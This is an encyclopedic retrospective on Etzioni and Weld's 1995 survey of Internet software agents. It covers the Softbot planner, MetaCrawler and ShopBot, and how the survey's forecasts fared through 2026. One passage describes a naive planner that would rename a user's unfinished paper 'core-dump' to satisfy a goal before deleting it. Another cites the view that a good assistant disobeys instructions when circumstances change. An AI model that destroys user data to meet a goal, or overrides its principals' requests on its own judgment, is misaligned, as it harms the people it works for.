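# Etzioni and Weld's 1995 forecast "Intelligent Agents on the Internet: Fact, Fiction, and Forecast"

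## What did the article say an Internet agent was, and what could one do in 1995?

*Intelligent Agents on the Internet: Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* is a six-page survey article by Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington. It appeared in August 1995 in IEEE Expert, a magazine about applied artificial intelligence. It covers software agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf and have some control over how they do so. Etzioni and Weld separated agents that worked from agents that companies had only advertised, described one that their own group was building, and predicted how people would use the Internet once such programs matured.

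Etzioni and Weld both worked on planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to search for a sequence of actions that will achieve a stated goal. Weld came to the University of Washington from MIT in 1988. Etzioni came from Carnegie Mellon in 1991 and started the Internet Softbots project that autumn. Their shorter 1994 paper, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, describes the project and includes many of the details that the 1995 survey leaves out.

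The Web they wrote about was small but growing very fast. Mauldin, in *Measuring the Web with Lycos*, put its size at no fewer than 2.8 million addresses in February 1995. By the end of October, Lycos (1995) had become a company and was counting 11.7 million pages on 103,059 servers. Finding a particular page could take several searches. In March, Riddle (1995), a systems programmer at Rice University, wanted technical information about Telescript, General Magic's language for network agents. He told a mailing list of Web developers, in *Telescript information*, that Lycos was the sixth search index he had tried and the first to find anything.

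Telescript also contributed a lot to the excitement about agents. In 1994, Steve Steinberg of Wired magazine put intelligent agents on a "hype list" and blamed General Magic for reviving the idea (the entry is in Elon University's database of early Internet predictions). He warned that agents would disappoint customers even more than the "natural-language" interfaces that database companies had promoted in the 1980s. Nwana (1996), in *Software Agents*, cited a market research firm's prediction that agent products would be worth at least $3.9 billion in the United States and Europe by 2000, up from an estimated $476 million in 1995, but thought it might be too optimistic. Nwana also saw no chance that researchers would ever agree on a definition of "agent".

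Etzioni and Weld addressed the confusion partly by adding short boxes marked Fact, Fiction or Forecast to an otherwise conventional survey. They labelled three predictions as forecasts. The first is that cute agent personalities will thrive in entertainment but fail in operating systems and business software, and that Microsoft's cartoon-guided "Bob" interface will fail too. The second is that programs that choose among search engines and prune their results will appear within two years. The third is that the Internet and the Web will eventually be hidden beneath other software. Etzioni and Weld also made other predictions in passing, without labelling them.

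### The case for delegating

The article begins by contrasting the Internet with electric motors. The average American home had more than twenty motors, but people noticed the clean laundry and the music rather than the motors. The Internet was becoming more conspicuous every day. Etzioni and Weld saw two ways for agents to reverse this, which they called abstraction and distraction. With abstraction, a person states what information she wants and the agent works out where it is and how to fetch it. With distraction, the agent has a persona that takes her mind off a tedious job. They expected abstraction to win for information agents.

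Etzioni and Weld wanted to replace direct manipulation, the interface style in which the user clicks on, drags and drops icons. They accepted it for printing a file or starting a program on one's own machine, but argued that it does not scale to searching a massive network, where a user cannot drag an object she has not yet found. They quoted Alan Kay, a pioneer of the graphical interface, who thought searching hundreds of networks was a job for background processes, and Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, who compared managing computer files to making a bed, a task he could do but would gladly delegate. In a 1995 interview that Elon University also records, Pattie Maes, who led agent research at the Media Lab, similarly doubted that better interfaces would be enough.

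This is testimony from visionaries, and the article cites no study in which people tried both styles. Etzioni and Weld also granted that some people enjoy browsing. Better support comes from one of their Fact boxes, which reports at least 1,500 information brokerages with human staff in the United States, so customers were already paying other people to search for them.

The article opens with Mark Weiser's remark that the most profound technologies are "those that disappear", but Weiser was hostile to intelligent agents. OSNews' *computers should not act like human beings* reproduces an essay in which he asked why a computer should resemble a human being, and noted how much time and attention it takes to keep even a team of two running smoothly. His question is mostly an objection to personas, which Etzioni and Weld also disliked. His point about teams is harder for them to answer, because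 a person who delegates a task still has to explain it. They accepted that delegation is useful only if stating the goal is easier than doing the job.

### What counted as an agent

Etzioni and Weld defined an agent as "someone who acts on your behalf", like a travel agent or an insurance agent. They added six qualities that researchers had proposed as desirable.

The first is autonomy, which has four parts. A goal-oriented agent accepts a high-level request and decides how and where to satisfy it. A collaborative agent can modify a request, ask what the person meant, or refuse. A flexible agent chooses its actions and their order to suit its environment, rather than following a script. A self-starting agent can sense a change in its environment and decide when to act, whereas an ordinary program waits for someone to launch it. In a footnote to the 1994 paper, Etzioni and Weld explained that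 an agent might refuse a request because it may be unethical or dangerous. They addressed that danger in separate work on agent safety.

The remaining five are temporal continuity (the program keeps running after it has answered), character (a believable personality and emotional state), communication with people and other agents, adaptation to the user and to changes in the environment, and mobility (moving from one machine to another). No agent in 1995 had all six, and researchers disagreed about their relative importance. Nwana's minimum list, for example, consisted of autonomy, learning and cooperation, and omitted character.

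Mobility was the most heavily advertised feature of agents. When General Magic and AT&T announced a messaging service built on Telescript, they described mobile agents that go to "places" on a network and perform tasks there for a user. BusinessWeek wrote in 1995, in a passage preserved by Elon University, that such an agent could search the Net for the best deal on a 30-year mortgage and order the application form. Etzioni and Weld used their first Fiction box for the idea that General Magic already had intelligent agents roaming the Internet. They pointed out that the company had instead developed a language for writing mobile agents that followed scripts. By Etzioni and Weld's own list, such agents were not fully flexible. The agents could also travel only to machines that ran a Telescript interpreter, and few did.

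### From backseat driver to concierge

The survey orders its systems by how sophisticated they are and how fully they hide the network from the user. Tour guides, which help a person decide which link to follow next, rank lowest. The survey's example is WebWatcher, from Carnegie Mellon. The user filled in a form describing what she wanted, and WebWatcher returned her to a copy of the page she had come from, with the most promising links highlighted. Every link on that copy led back through WebWatcher, so the program could give her new advice on each page she visited until she clicked "I found it" or "I give up".

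Armstrong, Freitag and colleagues (1995), in *WebWatcher*, tested the advice on records of 30 search sessions. One learning method ranked the link the user had chosen first in 30% of cases and among the top three in 54%. A random pick succeeded 6% of the time, on pages averaging 16 links. These numbers are respectable, but the test was narrow, since all three users were looking for technical papers and started from the same page. The score also measures agreement with the users' choices, which may have been wrong. Whatever its accuracy, a tour guide draws a person further into the Web, and a badly designed one becomes what the article calls a "backseat driver", making annoying suggestions at every turn.

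The next step up was the indexing agent, the article's name for a search engine such as Lycos, InfoSeek or WebCrawler, which Brian Pinkerton had built in Etzioni and Weld's department. An indexing agent scans the Web, stores the words it finds, and answers a keyword query with a list of pages. The article compared it to a taxi driver who takes the passenger to an address and drives off, even though the address might be wrong. Etzioni and Weld gave several reasons why a search could lead to the wrong page. Keywords were a clumsy way to ask for a reliable florist in Chicago or the fax number of the White House. The index was the same for every user, and it left out the contents of databases. False hits also multiplied as the Web grew.

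Pinkerton's experience with WebCrawler supports part of this. After its first six months, WebCrawler covered nearly 50,000 documents. Pinkerton reported in *Finding What People Want* that it returned enough relevant pages but mixed them with many irrelevant ones, partly because the average query was only 1.5 words long. Use still grew from 30,000 searches a day to 2.5 million within a year, Pinkerton told The New York Times in *Digital Equipment Offers Web Browsers Its Super Spider* (1995).

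FAQ-Finder, from the University of Chicago, was even more selective. Newsgroups and support staffs kept files of frequently asked questions with their answers, and FAQ-Finder matched a question in ordinary English against an index of those files. It could answer only questions already covered in them, but Etzioni and Weld thought it could become much more reliable than a general index because it searched a much smaller and tidier collection than the Web.

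All these systems depended on the answer being online somewhere. In their second Fiction box, Etzioni and Weld rejected the assumption that all information would eventually be on the Internet. They followed Henry Kautz and colleagues, who had argued that much of what people look for exists only in other people's heads. In such cases, an agent might do better to find the right expert and put the questioner in touch with them.

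### The Internet Softbot

The highest level on the scale is the concierge, an agent that saves the user from having to navigate the Internet at all. Etzioni and Weld's candidate was their own prototype, the Internet Softbot, the successor to a program named Rodney. A softbot, or software robot, uses commands in place of a mobile robot's wheels and camera. The Internet Softbot acted through commands such as *ftp*, which copies files between machines, *lpr*, which prints, and *mail*. It sensed its environment by reading the output of commands such as *ls*, which lists the files in a directory, and *finger*, which looks up a user on a machine. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Etzioni had defended this choice against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted AI research to rest on mobile robots. Etzioni argued that software environments are real too, and that they let researchers study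 planning without first having to solve vision and movement.

The Softbot could watch for an event and notify its user, keep a condition true (for example, that everyone in a group can read the files in a shared directory), and find or manipulate objects such as files and printers. The user said what she wanted and the program chose the commands. It accepted goals in a rich subset of first-order logic, with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Few people want to type logic, so the group supplied forms. In the 1994 paper Etzioni and Weld showed a form for sending the budget memos, but no drafts, to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon. The Softbot translated it into a goal that amounts to this, with *d* standing for any file:

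∀*d* [ memo(*d*) ∧ about-budget(*d*) ∧ ¬contains-"draft"(*d*) → delivered(*d*, Mitchell) ]

The Softbot still had to work out which Mitchell the user meant. One *finger* command listed every Mitchell at the university, and the Softbot asked the user to choose only if there were several. If the user had left out the university, searching the whole Internet would have been impractical, so the Softbot would first have asked for Mitchell's workplace, city or field of interest.

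Etzioni and Weld gave the size of each module as a share of the code, with the last tenth going to miscellaneous support.

| Module | Share of code | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Task manager | 10% | Schedules all activity, including planning itself |
| XII planner | 25% | Searches for actions that will achieve the goal |
| Model manager | 25% | Stores everything the Softbot has observed |
| Internet domain models | 30% | Describe commands, services, people and machines |

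The largest share went to describing the Internet. Each command has a model that lists what must be true before the Softbot can use it, and what will be true or what the Softbot will have learned afterwards. The model of *netfind*, a service for finding e-mail addresses, requires a person's name and either a city or an institution. If the institution is missing, the Softbot makes finding it a goal and might search a bibliographic database for a technical report that names the person's employer.

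The planner chained such steps together. It was a "least-commitment" planner, which gradually adds actions and constraints to a plan and leaves the order of two steps open until one threatens to undo the other. It also distinguished actions that change the world from actions that only observe it. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal illustrated the need for this distinction with the goal of finding a file named "core-dump". A planner that ignores the distinction can achieve the goal by renaming the user's unfinished paper "core-dump", which would be disastrous if the next step is to delete the file.

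### Planning with gaps in its knowledge

The article's main worked example is the request "Get all of Kambhampati's technical reports that aren't stored locally." (Subbarao Kambhampati was a fellow planning researcher.) The *ftp* command cannot process it, since it has no notion of "all" and no record of what the user already has. An older planner would also have failed, for a less obvious reason. Such planners turn "every report" into a list and plan for each item, on the assumption that they know of every object that exists. At the start the Softbot has no list. It therefore has to act before it can finish planning:

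1. It runs commands to find the machine on which Kambhampati keeps the reports.
2. It connects to that machine and reads which reports are there.
3. It checks which of them the user already has.
4. Now that it knows exactly which reports are missing, it plans the *ftp* commands that will fetch them, and runs them.

The alternative was to plan in advance for every possible state of Kambhampati's machine, and the number of such branches grows exponentially. Mixing planning with action also has a drawback, because some actions are irreversible. A planner that deletes a file while still exploring its options may make a reachable goal unreachable. The 1994 paper advertised modern planning algorithms as provably complete, meaning that they find a plan whenever one exists. But Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) conceded in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* that completeness had no clear definition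 for XII ("eXecution and Incomplete Information").

Step 4 requires the Softbot to have grounds for concluding that its list is complete. Ordinary databases make the closed-world assumption that whatever they do not contain is false. That assumption is absurd for the Internet because no program can know the contents of every machine. But a program that never assumes its information is complete can never finish a job that asks for "all" of something or the "cheapest". A travel agent looking for the cheapest direct flight consults certain databases and then assumes that no other relevant flight exists. The group's most original contribution was to let the Softbot draw the same kind of conclusion about limited areas, using what the group called local closed-world information. Once the Softbot has consulted SABRE, the airline reservation system, it can conclude that it has the price of every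 flight between two cities. If the user then adds that the carrier must be United, it can answer from memory. If it learns of a new flight or an unspecified fare increase, it withdraws the conclusion and has to look again.

Golden and colleagues made the idea precise. The Softbot keeps one store of facts and a second store of statements written LCW(Φ), where Φ is a pattern such as "file *f* is in directory /tex". LCW(Φ) means that every true instance of Φ is already in the store of facts. To check a statement, the program first looks for it among the facts. If it is absent, the statement is false if an LCW statement covers it and unknown otherwise. Listing a directory with *ls -a* creates an LCW statement for the files in it. Compressing one of those files makes its length unknown, so any LCW statement about the lengths of all the files no longer holds.

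They also tested the LCW mechanism by running the planner with and without it on two sets of file-handling problems. On the first set, 22 problems of which 13 had a solution, the planner examined 420 plans with LCW and 3,707 without, and executed 55 steps against 724. On the second, 14 problems that all had solutions, it examined 373 plans with LCW and 1,002 without. Much of the gain on the first set probably came from stopping early on the impossible problems, where the planner without LCW kept searching. The figures understate the gap, because the planner without LCW hit a time limit on nine problems across the two sets. But the tests covered only files on a UNIX system. The theory assumed that the world changes more slowly than the planner works, which is a safer assumption for those files than for airline fares. In practice, the group attached expiry dates to the information the Softbot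 had stored.

Etzioni and Weld wrote that planning with incomplete information was "certainly not 'solved'", and the Softbot relied on extensive hand-written rules that told its planner where to search. It did not accept requests in ordinary English and had little ability to refine a goal in conversation with its user. They called its collaborative, communicative and adaptive abilities rudimentary. It was not mobile either. Rodney's designers had counted mobility, and even self-cloning, among a softbot's characteristics, but Etzioni and Weld saw no loss, because a program that can send commands to distant machines doesn't need to move to them, and travelling might expose its user's goals and preferences. The Softbot had temporal continuity in principle, but in practice it rarely ran for more than a few days before someone had to reboot it.

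## Which of the near-term forecasts came true?

Five of Etzioni and Weld's predictions could be checked within a few years. Two, about cute personas and programs that choose among search engines, were marked as forecasts. The other three, made in passing, were about the future of search engines, labels describing the meaning of web pages, and agents that travel between machines.

### Microsoft Bob and its descendants

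Etzioni and Weld expected cute characters to have "tremendous impact" in entertainment but not at work. They wrote that Microsoft Bob would "become extinct" for the same reason that car buyers had rejected talking cars.

Bob ran on top of Windows and replaced the desktop with a cartoon room. The user clicked on a calendar or a checkbook to open a program, and a character such as Rover the dog gave instructions in speech balloons. Bill Gates presented it in January 1995 as the first of a new kind of "social interface". Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010) recounts that analysts took the idea seriously, and one called Bob another nail in Apple's coffin. Most reviewers disliked the program, and their reviews had been appearing for months when Etzioni and Weld finished their manuscript on 30 May. Their prediction therefore contradicted Microsoft and the analysts, but not most reviewers.

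The research firm PC Data counted about 58,000 sales of Bob, while Windows 95 sold about 2.75 million copies at retail in its first month. Microsoft dropped Bob in early 1996.

It is less clear that Bob failed for the reason Etzioni and Weld gave. Gates blamed the hardware, since Bob needed eight megabytes of memory, twice what a typical home computer had. A product manager thought Microsoft had talked too much about the interface and too little about what the program did. Windows 95 arrived five months later and left beginners with less need for a simplified shell. Bob was also a poor test of business software because Microsoft designed it for novices at home and deliberately made it look unlike an office program, as Winograd explains in *Microsoft Bob*.

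Clippy, the animated paper clip in Office 97, was a better test. It came with software that people already used at work, so neither a separate price nor obscurity can explain its failure. Its code was so similar to Bob's that users could drag Bob's characters into Office. Microsoft turned Clippy off by default in 2001, and a product manager explained that Office had become so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful" (Microsoft, 2001). Microsoft removed it in Office 2007. Rover meanwhile returned as the search assistant in Windows XP, but Microsoft dropped it from the next version of Windows.

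Microsoft tried again in October 2025 with Mico, a character that reacted on screen while a person talked to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. *Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed* (The Star, 2025) describes it as a floating cartoon face shaped like a blob or flame. In August 2026 Microsoft began removing Mico from voice conversations as part of merging Copilot's consumer and business apps. GeekWire linked the removal to a new strategy. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, had tried to win users from ChatGPT through warmth and personality. Jacob Andreou, who took over Copilot in March 2026, told his staff to concentrate on "real work".

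This fits the forecast, but it is stronger evidence of Microsoft's priorities than of what users like. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* gives no usage figures, Mico continues as a tutor for students, and people can still talk to Copilot aloud. Cartoon characters keep failing in work software, while conversation has done well without them. Technologizer had already noticed in 2010 that Siri, then a new iPhone app, answered in conversational speech balloons but had no character.

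The entertainment half of the forecast took longer to come true on a large scale. The best evidence for it is the companion chatbot, which Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026) defines as a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship rather than a task. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). In China, ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang, earned more on Apple devices in the first quarter of 2026 than any other generative AI app, according to Sensor Tower data reported in Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026). Maoxiang has usually had one to two million monthly users, while ByteDance's general assistant, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users.

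Popularity has not guaranteed a profit. Character.ai, a companion platform, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with about 12 million users. From January to August it had spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company also faced lawsuits from families who claimed that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Etzioni and Weld were still right about both markets, because they had predicted impact rather than profit or benefit. Their two categories didn't quite fit companions, though, since many people use them for something closer to friendship than to entertainment.

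### Brokers within two years

The second labelled forecast, more specific than the first, was an "Automated Information Broker" that would choose search engines by "cost of access, coverage, and speed" and use clues about each page to filter the results. A user could, for example, ask only for product catalogues from AT&T or US West. Etzioni and Weld disclosed that their university was developing such a broker.

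That program was MetaCrawler. Erik Selberg, a graduate student in the Softbot group, created it in April 1995, the month before the manuscript's date, and it opened to the public on 7 July, before the article was in print. The forecast was therefore partly an announcement of existing work. Etzioni and Weld deserve some credit for seeing that the idea would matter, but very little for predicting its timing.

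MetaCrawler kept no index of its own. It sent each query to six search services at once, merged their answers and removed duplicates. On request, it downloaded the pages to check that they still existed and contained the words searched for. In *Multi-Service Search and Comparison Using the MetaCrawler*, Selberg and Etzioni analysed 50,878 queries from the first three months. Lycos had returned 35% of the links that users followed, more than any other service. Someone using only Lycos would have missed almost two thirds of the pages that MetaCrawler's users opened. Although a click does not prove that a page was useful, and Lycos might have found some of the missing pages with a differently worded query, the gap is large enough to show that searching several engines was worthwhile in 1995.

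The logs also supported the prediction about pruning. Requiring or excluding particular words removed about 40% of results, checking for dead pages removed 15%, and restricting results by place or type of site removed 21%. Together these features could remove up to 75%. By 1996 a user could limit a search to a single organisation's pages, such as those at boeing.com, which is almost exactly the AT&T example. But the user had to ask for most of this pruning, and an average query took 139 seconds when pages were checked, compared with 26 seconds when they weren't.

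MetaCrawler sent every query to every search service rather than choosing among them. It still did so when Selberg and Etzioni (1996) reported more than 150,000 queries a day in *The MetaCrawler Architecture for Resource Aggregation on the Web*. They left selection to future work and named SavvySearch as a model. SavvySearch, which Daniel Dreilinger of Colorado State University had released in May 1995, sent each query to the services that suited it best. Each half of the forecast had thus come true in some form before Etzioni and Weld's article appeared, but in two different programs.

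Brokers did not need to choose by cost, because search stayed free for most people. InfoSeek charged for its commercial service, but almost every other large engine relied on advertising. This created a problem Etzioni and Weld had not anticipated. MetaCrawler filtered out the advertisements along with the irrelevant results, so it used the engines' computers and deprived their owners of income. Selberg and Etzioni suggested sharing the revenue or passing the advertisements on to users. They also recognized that the engines could block MetaCrawler.

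### Search engines and the growing Web

MetaCrawler was useful only while there was, in its designers' words, "no central complete search service". They expected this to remain true, citing studies that found a complete index of the Web virtually impossible. Etzioni and Weld had gone further in the 1995 survey, concluding that the growing number of false hits was "rendering indexing agents unsatisfactory".

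For a few years this forecast looked right. In *Netbot shops the Internet's myriad malls* (Baker, 1997), an analyst complained that a search for Elton John's records would return 50 million hits, fewer than 10% of them related to him. The number of hits was surely exaggerated, but the complaint was common.

The argument assumed that an engine would go on judging a page mainly by the words on it. MetaCrawler had already found one alternative, which was to use agreement among the engines. It converted each engine's scores to a scale from 0 to 1,000 and added them up whenever several engines returned the same page, so that they in effect voted. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then graduate students at Stanford, described a search engine called Google that counted the votes of the Web's own authors. Its PageRank method treats a link as a recommendation, and gives more weight to a recommendation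 from a page that itself has many. The score of a page *A* is

PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* [ PR(*T*₁)/C(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₙ)/C(*T*ₙ) ]

where *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the pages that link to *A*, C(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, and *d* is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. A page divides its influence among all the pages it links to. Since every score depends on others, the program starts with rough values and recalculates them until they settle.

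PageRank pushed most of the false hits so far down the list that few people ever saw them, although it did not reduce the number of pages that matched a query. As the web grew, it also gained more links, which provided more evidence about which pages were worth reading. Etzioni and Weld correctly predicted that matches would multiply, but they were wrong that this would make search engines unsatisfactory. Once a single engine ranked pages well, people also had little reason to consult six. Brokers survived mainly in markets such as air travel and hotels, where the valuable information is in separate databases and prices change constantly.

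### Reading pages without labels

In their list of research challenges, Etzioni and Weld wrote that "semantic mark-up formats will be crucial" until software could fully process natural language. Semantic markup would add labels to a web page that identify, for example, one number as a price and another as a telephone number. HTML, the language of web pages, has codes for formatting, such as bold text and new paragraphs, but lacks these labels.

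Two years later, in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997) found it "difficult to imagine" a markup language expressive enough for the whole Web yet simple enough for everyone to adopt. They had also built a program, ShopBot, that worked without one.

ShopBot compared prices at online stores. It relied on the fact that stores arrange their pages for the convenience of human shoppers. A store usually has a search form, describes all its products in the same layout, and starts each description on a new line. Given only the address of a store's home page, ShopBot worked out the store's format as follows:

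1. It followed links from the home page to find forms, and discarded those that asked for such things as a name and address.
2. It filled in each remaining form, using hand-written rules to match the form's fields to attributes such as a product's name.
3. It searched for a nonsense product to learn what the store's "not found" page looked like.
4. It searched for several popular products and removed the top and bottom matter that all the successful pages shared.
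5. It reduced each remaining line to its layout, ignoring the actual words. A line might become "list item, text, link, text".
6. It scored each layout by how many of its lines contained text, a price, or required details such as the product's name. It took the layout with the highest score to be the store's format for products.

ShopBot repeated this for every form and kept the one with the best score. Learning a store took five to fifteen minutes, and ShopBot had to do it again only if the store redesigned its site. When a person later asked for a product, ShopBot searched all the stores in parallel and sorted the offers by price.

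Doorenbos and colleagues tested it with seven people who had used the Netscape browser but were new to shopping online. Each person looked for the best prices on four software products.

| Group | People | Mean time (min:sec) | Navigator | eXceed | Word | Quicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopBot | 3 | 13:20 | $30.71 | $373.06 | $282.71 | $42.95 |
| Netscape's search tools and a list of 12 stores | 2 | 112:30 | $38.21 | not found | $282.71 | $41.50 |
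| Netscape's search tools only | 2 | 58:30 | $40.95 | $610.00 | $294.97 | $42.95 |

People given the list of stores took nearly twice as long, probably because they felt obliged to check every store. One of them found a lower price for Quicken than ShopBot did, at a store ShopBot did not cover. Each group had only two or three people, so the averages are rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 45 minutes or more.

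The second test was whether ShopBot could shop at unfamiliar stores. An independent person found ten software vendors with search forms, and ShopBot could shop at all ten. But the designers had already studied four of them, and ShopBot needed help at a fifth, where the search form could be reached only through a clickable image. At some stores ShopBot found a product but could not determine its price, and it could not tell a cheap upgrade from the full program. It was easy to adapt to another kind of product. A day's work on a description of music CDs let ShopBot use four CD stores, while BargainFinder, an agent whose programmers had written code for each store by hand, could use three.

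Etzioni and Weld founded a company, Netbot, in May 1996, and four venture capital firms invested more than $1 million. Its product, Jango, searched for books, cigars, computer products, movies, music and wine. A test version was available by June 1997. According to the University of Washington, Jango could decide which stores and review sites were relevant to a request, usually reported back in less than a minute, and could fill in the order form. Jango came closer than MetaCrawler to a broker that chooses its sources, although it chose among stores rather than search engines. It arrived within the forecast's two-year limit. In October 1997 the search company Excite agreed to buy Netbot for $35 million in shares, under Excite's *Agreement and Plan of Reorganization* (1997).

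In the abstract of a later talk, *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup*, Etzioni described Netbot as a company based on softbot technology. This is true of the general idea of delegation, but ShopBot relied on pattern matching and learning rather than on the Softbot's logical planner, and Selberg and Etzioni wrote that MetaCrawler and the Softbot used "radically different technologies". The group's most successful programs did narrow jobs and did not use the most ambitious part of its research.

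Semantic markup eventually spread, after search engines gave publishers a reason to add it. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling products, recipes, events and other things. Search engines use the labels to display prices or ratings beside a result. Five years later, schema.org's maintainers reported finding it on about 31% of pages in a sample of ten billion. The doubts of 1997 about adoption were therefore too strong, although publishers label only selected facts. Calling markup "crucial" was also too strong. ShopBot had shown that an agent could do useful work without it, and language models can now read ordinary pages directly. Etzioni and Weld expected the need for markup to end once software could do this.

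### Agents that stayed at home

The fifth prediction was really Etzioni and Weld's remark that the Softbot did not need to be mobile. General Magic had built Telescript on the opposite view. AT&T closed its Telescript messaging service in 1996, about two years after launching it. General Magic turned to voice services and shut down in 2002.

Telescript may have failed only because too few machines could run it, so its failure alone does not prove that mobile agents were a bad idea. MetaCrawler and ShopBot are better evidence, because both gathered information from many companies' computers by sending ordinary web requests, and the companies did not have to install anything.

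Programs did begin to move between machines in a more limited way. MetaCrawler put a heavy load on the university's network when many people asked it to check pages at once. Selberg and Etzioni therefore wrote JavaCrawler, a version in Java, then a new language, that browsers downloaded from the MetaCrawler site and ran on the user's machine. Browsers have downloaded and run code from websites ever since. But such a program moves only once, from a server to the user's machine, and sends its requests from there. It does not move from host to host on its owner's behalf, the kind of mobility Etzioni and Weld thought unnecessary.

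## Did the Web disappear behind agents, as they predicted?

The last labelled forecast in the article reads: "The Internet and the World Wide Web will eventually disappear." Etzioni and Weld meant that both would become invisible layers, like the machine instructions that processors still run but few programmers read now that they have higher-level languages. In the paragraph after this forecast, they named the people who would "refuse to be thrust directly onto the Information Superhighway": novices, busy executives, and users of handheld computers with slow cellular links. These people would rely on agents that could answer complex queries concisely and handle simple tasks without supervision.

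The forecast can never strictly fail, because "eventually" has no deadline. But the comparison with programming languages sets a high standard. Programmers can ignore machine instructions because the software that produces them almost never makes a mistake. By that standard, someone who has to check an agent's work against the original web pages is still using the Web.

### Handheld users kept tapping

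General Magic also expected handheld computers to depend on agents. Weber recounts in *Secrets of Siri* that the company planned a pocket communicator that would leave errands such as ordering lunch to software on the network. The pen-operated machines of the early 1990s were heavy, slow and expensive, and nearly all arrived years late.

By the time good handheld computers existed, people had less need of an agent to use them, because cellular links were much faster and touchscreens made pages and apps easy to operate. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen graded two similar forecasts of his own from the 1990s in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (2026). He had expected computers that infer what people want to start reaching everybody in 1996. Instead, the web and then the touchscreen arrived, and people kept operating computers by pointing for another 27 years. Apps did hide web addresses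 and the machinery beneath them, so part of the Internet disappeared as predicted, but users still navigated for themselves.

Siri was the best-known attempt to put a concierge on the phone. Etzioni and Weld had based their list of agent qualities partly on a 1994 paper co-written by Adam Cheyer, who later founded Siri with Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber. The founders wanted a general "do" engine that would coordinate many online services to finish a job. Apple bought the company in 2010 for an estimated $200 million and released Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. As Gruber remembers it, Steve Jobs wanted to spare people from having to "tap and type all the time", which is close to Etzioni and Weld's argument about handheld users.

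Apple built only part of the design. Siri could make an appointment, dial a number or suggest a restaurant, and Amazon's Alexa soon brought similar abilities to the home. Cheyer and Kittlaus tried again with Viv Labs, which Samsung bought in 2016, but Samsung did not adopt the full design either. Weber thinks the central difficulty was getting separate services to work together. For example, an agent ordering dinner has to check the travel time as well as find a good restaurant, or the food will arrive late.

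Researchers had noticed the shortage of agents before Siri existed. In *Agents and the Semantic Web*, James Hendler (2001), a leading advocate of semantic markup, described hearing a speaker argue that agents running errands around the Web were still a distant prospect. Hendler called this "far too pessimistic", though he agreed that the infrastructure was missing. Six years later, in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) conceded that there had been much research and talk but few real-world implementations. His column ran in the magazine that had published Etzioni and Weld, by then renamed IEEE Intelligent Systems. In the next issue, McBurney and Luck (2007) replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* that agent technologies were everywhere. Both views are defensible, since by 2007 many websites used programs that indexed pages or recommended products, but nobody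 could give an agent a list of errands and expect it to complete them.

### The case for staying in control

Some critics thought people had good reasons not to delegate to agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two debates the pair held that year. Ben Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, defined it by rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and a response on the screen within 100 milliseconds. He argued that people who can see and undo each step feel in control and will take responsibility for the result.

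One of Shneiderman's examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The chart had odd lines of dots, which his group at first suspected were a bug. Clicking on the dots showed that they were people brought in on the same day, in the same county, on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern.

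Maes replied that such displays suited trained people working with orderly data, whereas the Web was disorganised, changed constantly and attracted untrained users. She also didn't want to do some jobs herself, and said she would not repair her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface. But she called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said that users must be able to bypass an agent. She had worked only on tasks where mistakes did little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Her kind of delegation was more cautious than the one in Etzioni and Weld's forecast, where agents would carry out tasks unsupervised.

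Shneiderman also repeated an unnamed AI researcher's remark that thirty years of work on planning, Etzioni and Weld's own field, had been largely wasted because the designers neglected the interface. Users would admire a system and then ask to change settings that the designers had never exposed. In *Agents vs. direct manipulation*, Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues (1999) took the dispute to a panel at the World Wide Web conference, with Shneiderman among the speakers.

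In *Agents and Angels*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid worried less about interfaces than about delegation. They quoted a prediction that by 2005 at least a quarter of PC users would let personal agents anticipate their needs. They admired programs that searched and sorted information, but they pointed out that nobody can write instructions for every situation. People who delegate count on an assistant to disobey when circumstances change. A sensible stockbroker would hold back an order when the market had too few buyers or sellers, while online systems carried it out. Etzioni and Weld had an answer in principle, since their ideal agent could question or refuse a request.

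Brown and Duguid's point that people often discover what they want while choosing is harder to answer. They cite the anthropologist Jean Lave's study of supermarket shoppers. The shoppers set out with lists and afterwards explained their purchases as best buys or lowest prices, but in the aisles they had kept changing their goals and even their rules. An agent given the same list would have bought things the shopper would have decided against.

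### Answers came before errands

Etzioni and Weld expected agents to answer questions and carry out tasks, and answering questions has gone much further. In September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question and reads the reply gets roughly the "concise answers" of the forecast, and often has no reason to open the pages the information came from. For these people, the Web has partly become the invisible layer that Etzioni and Weld described.

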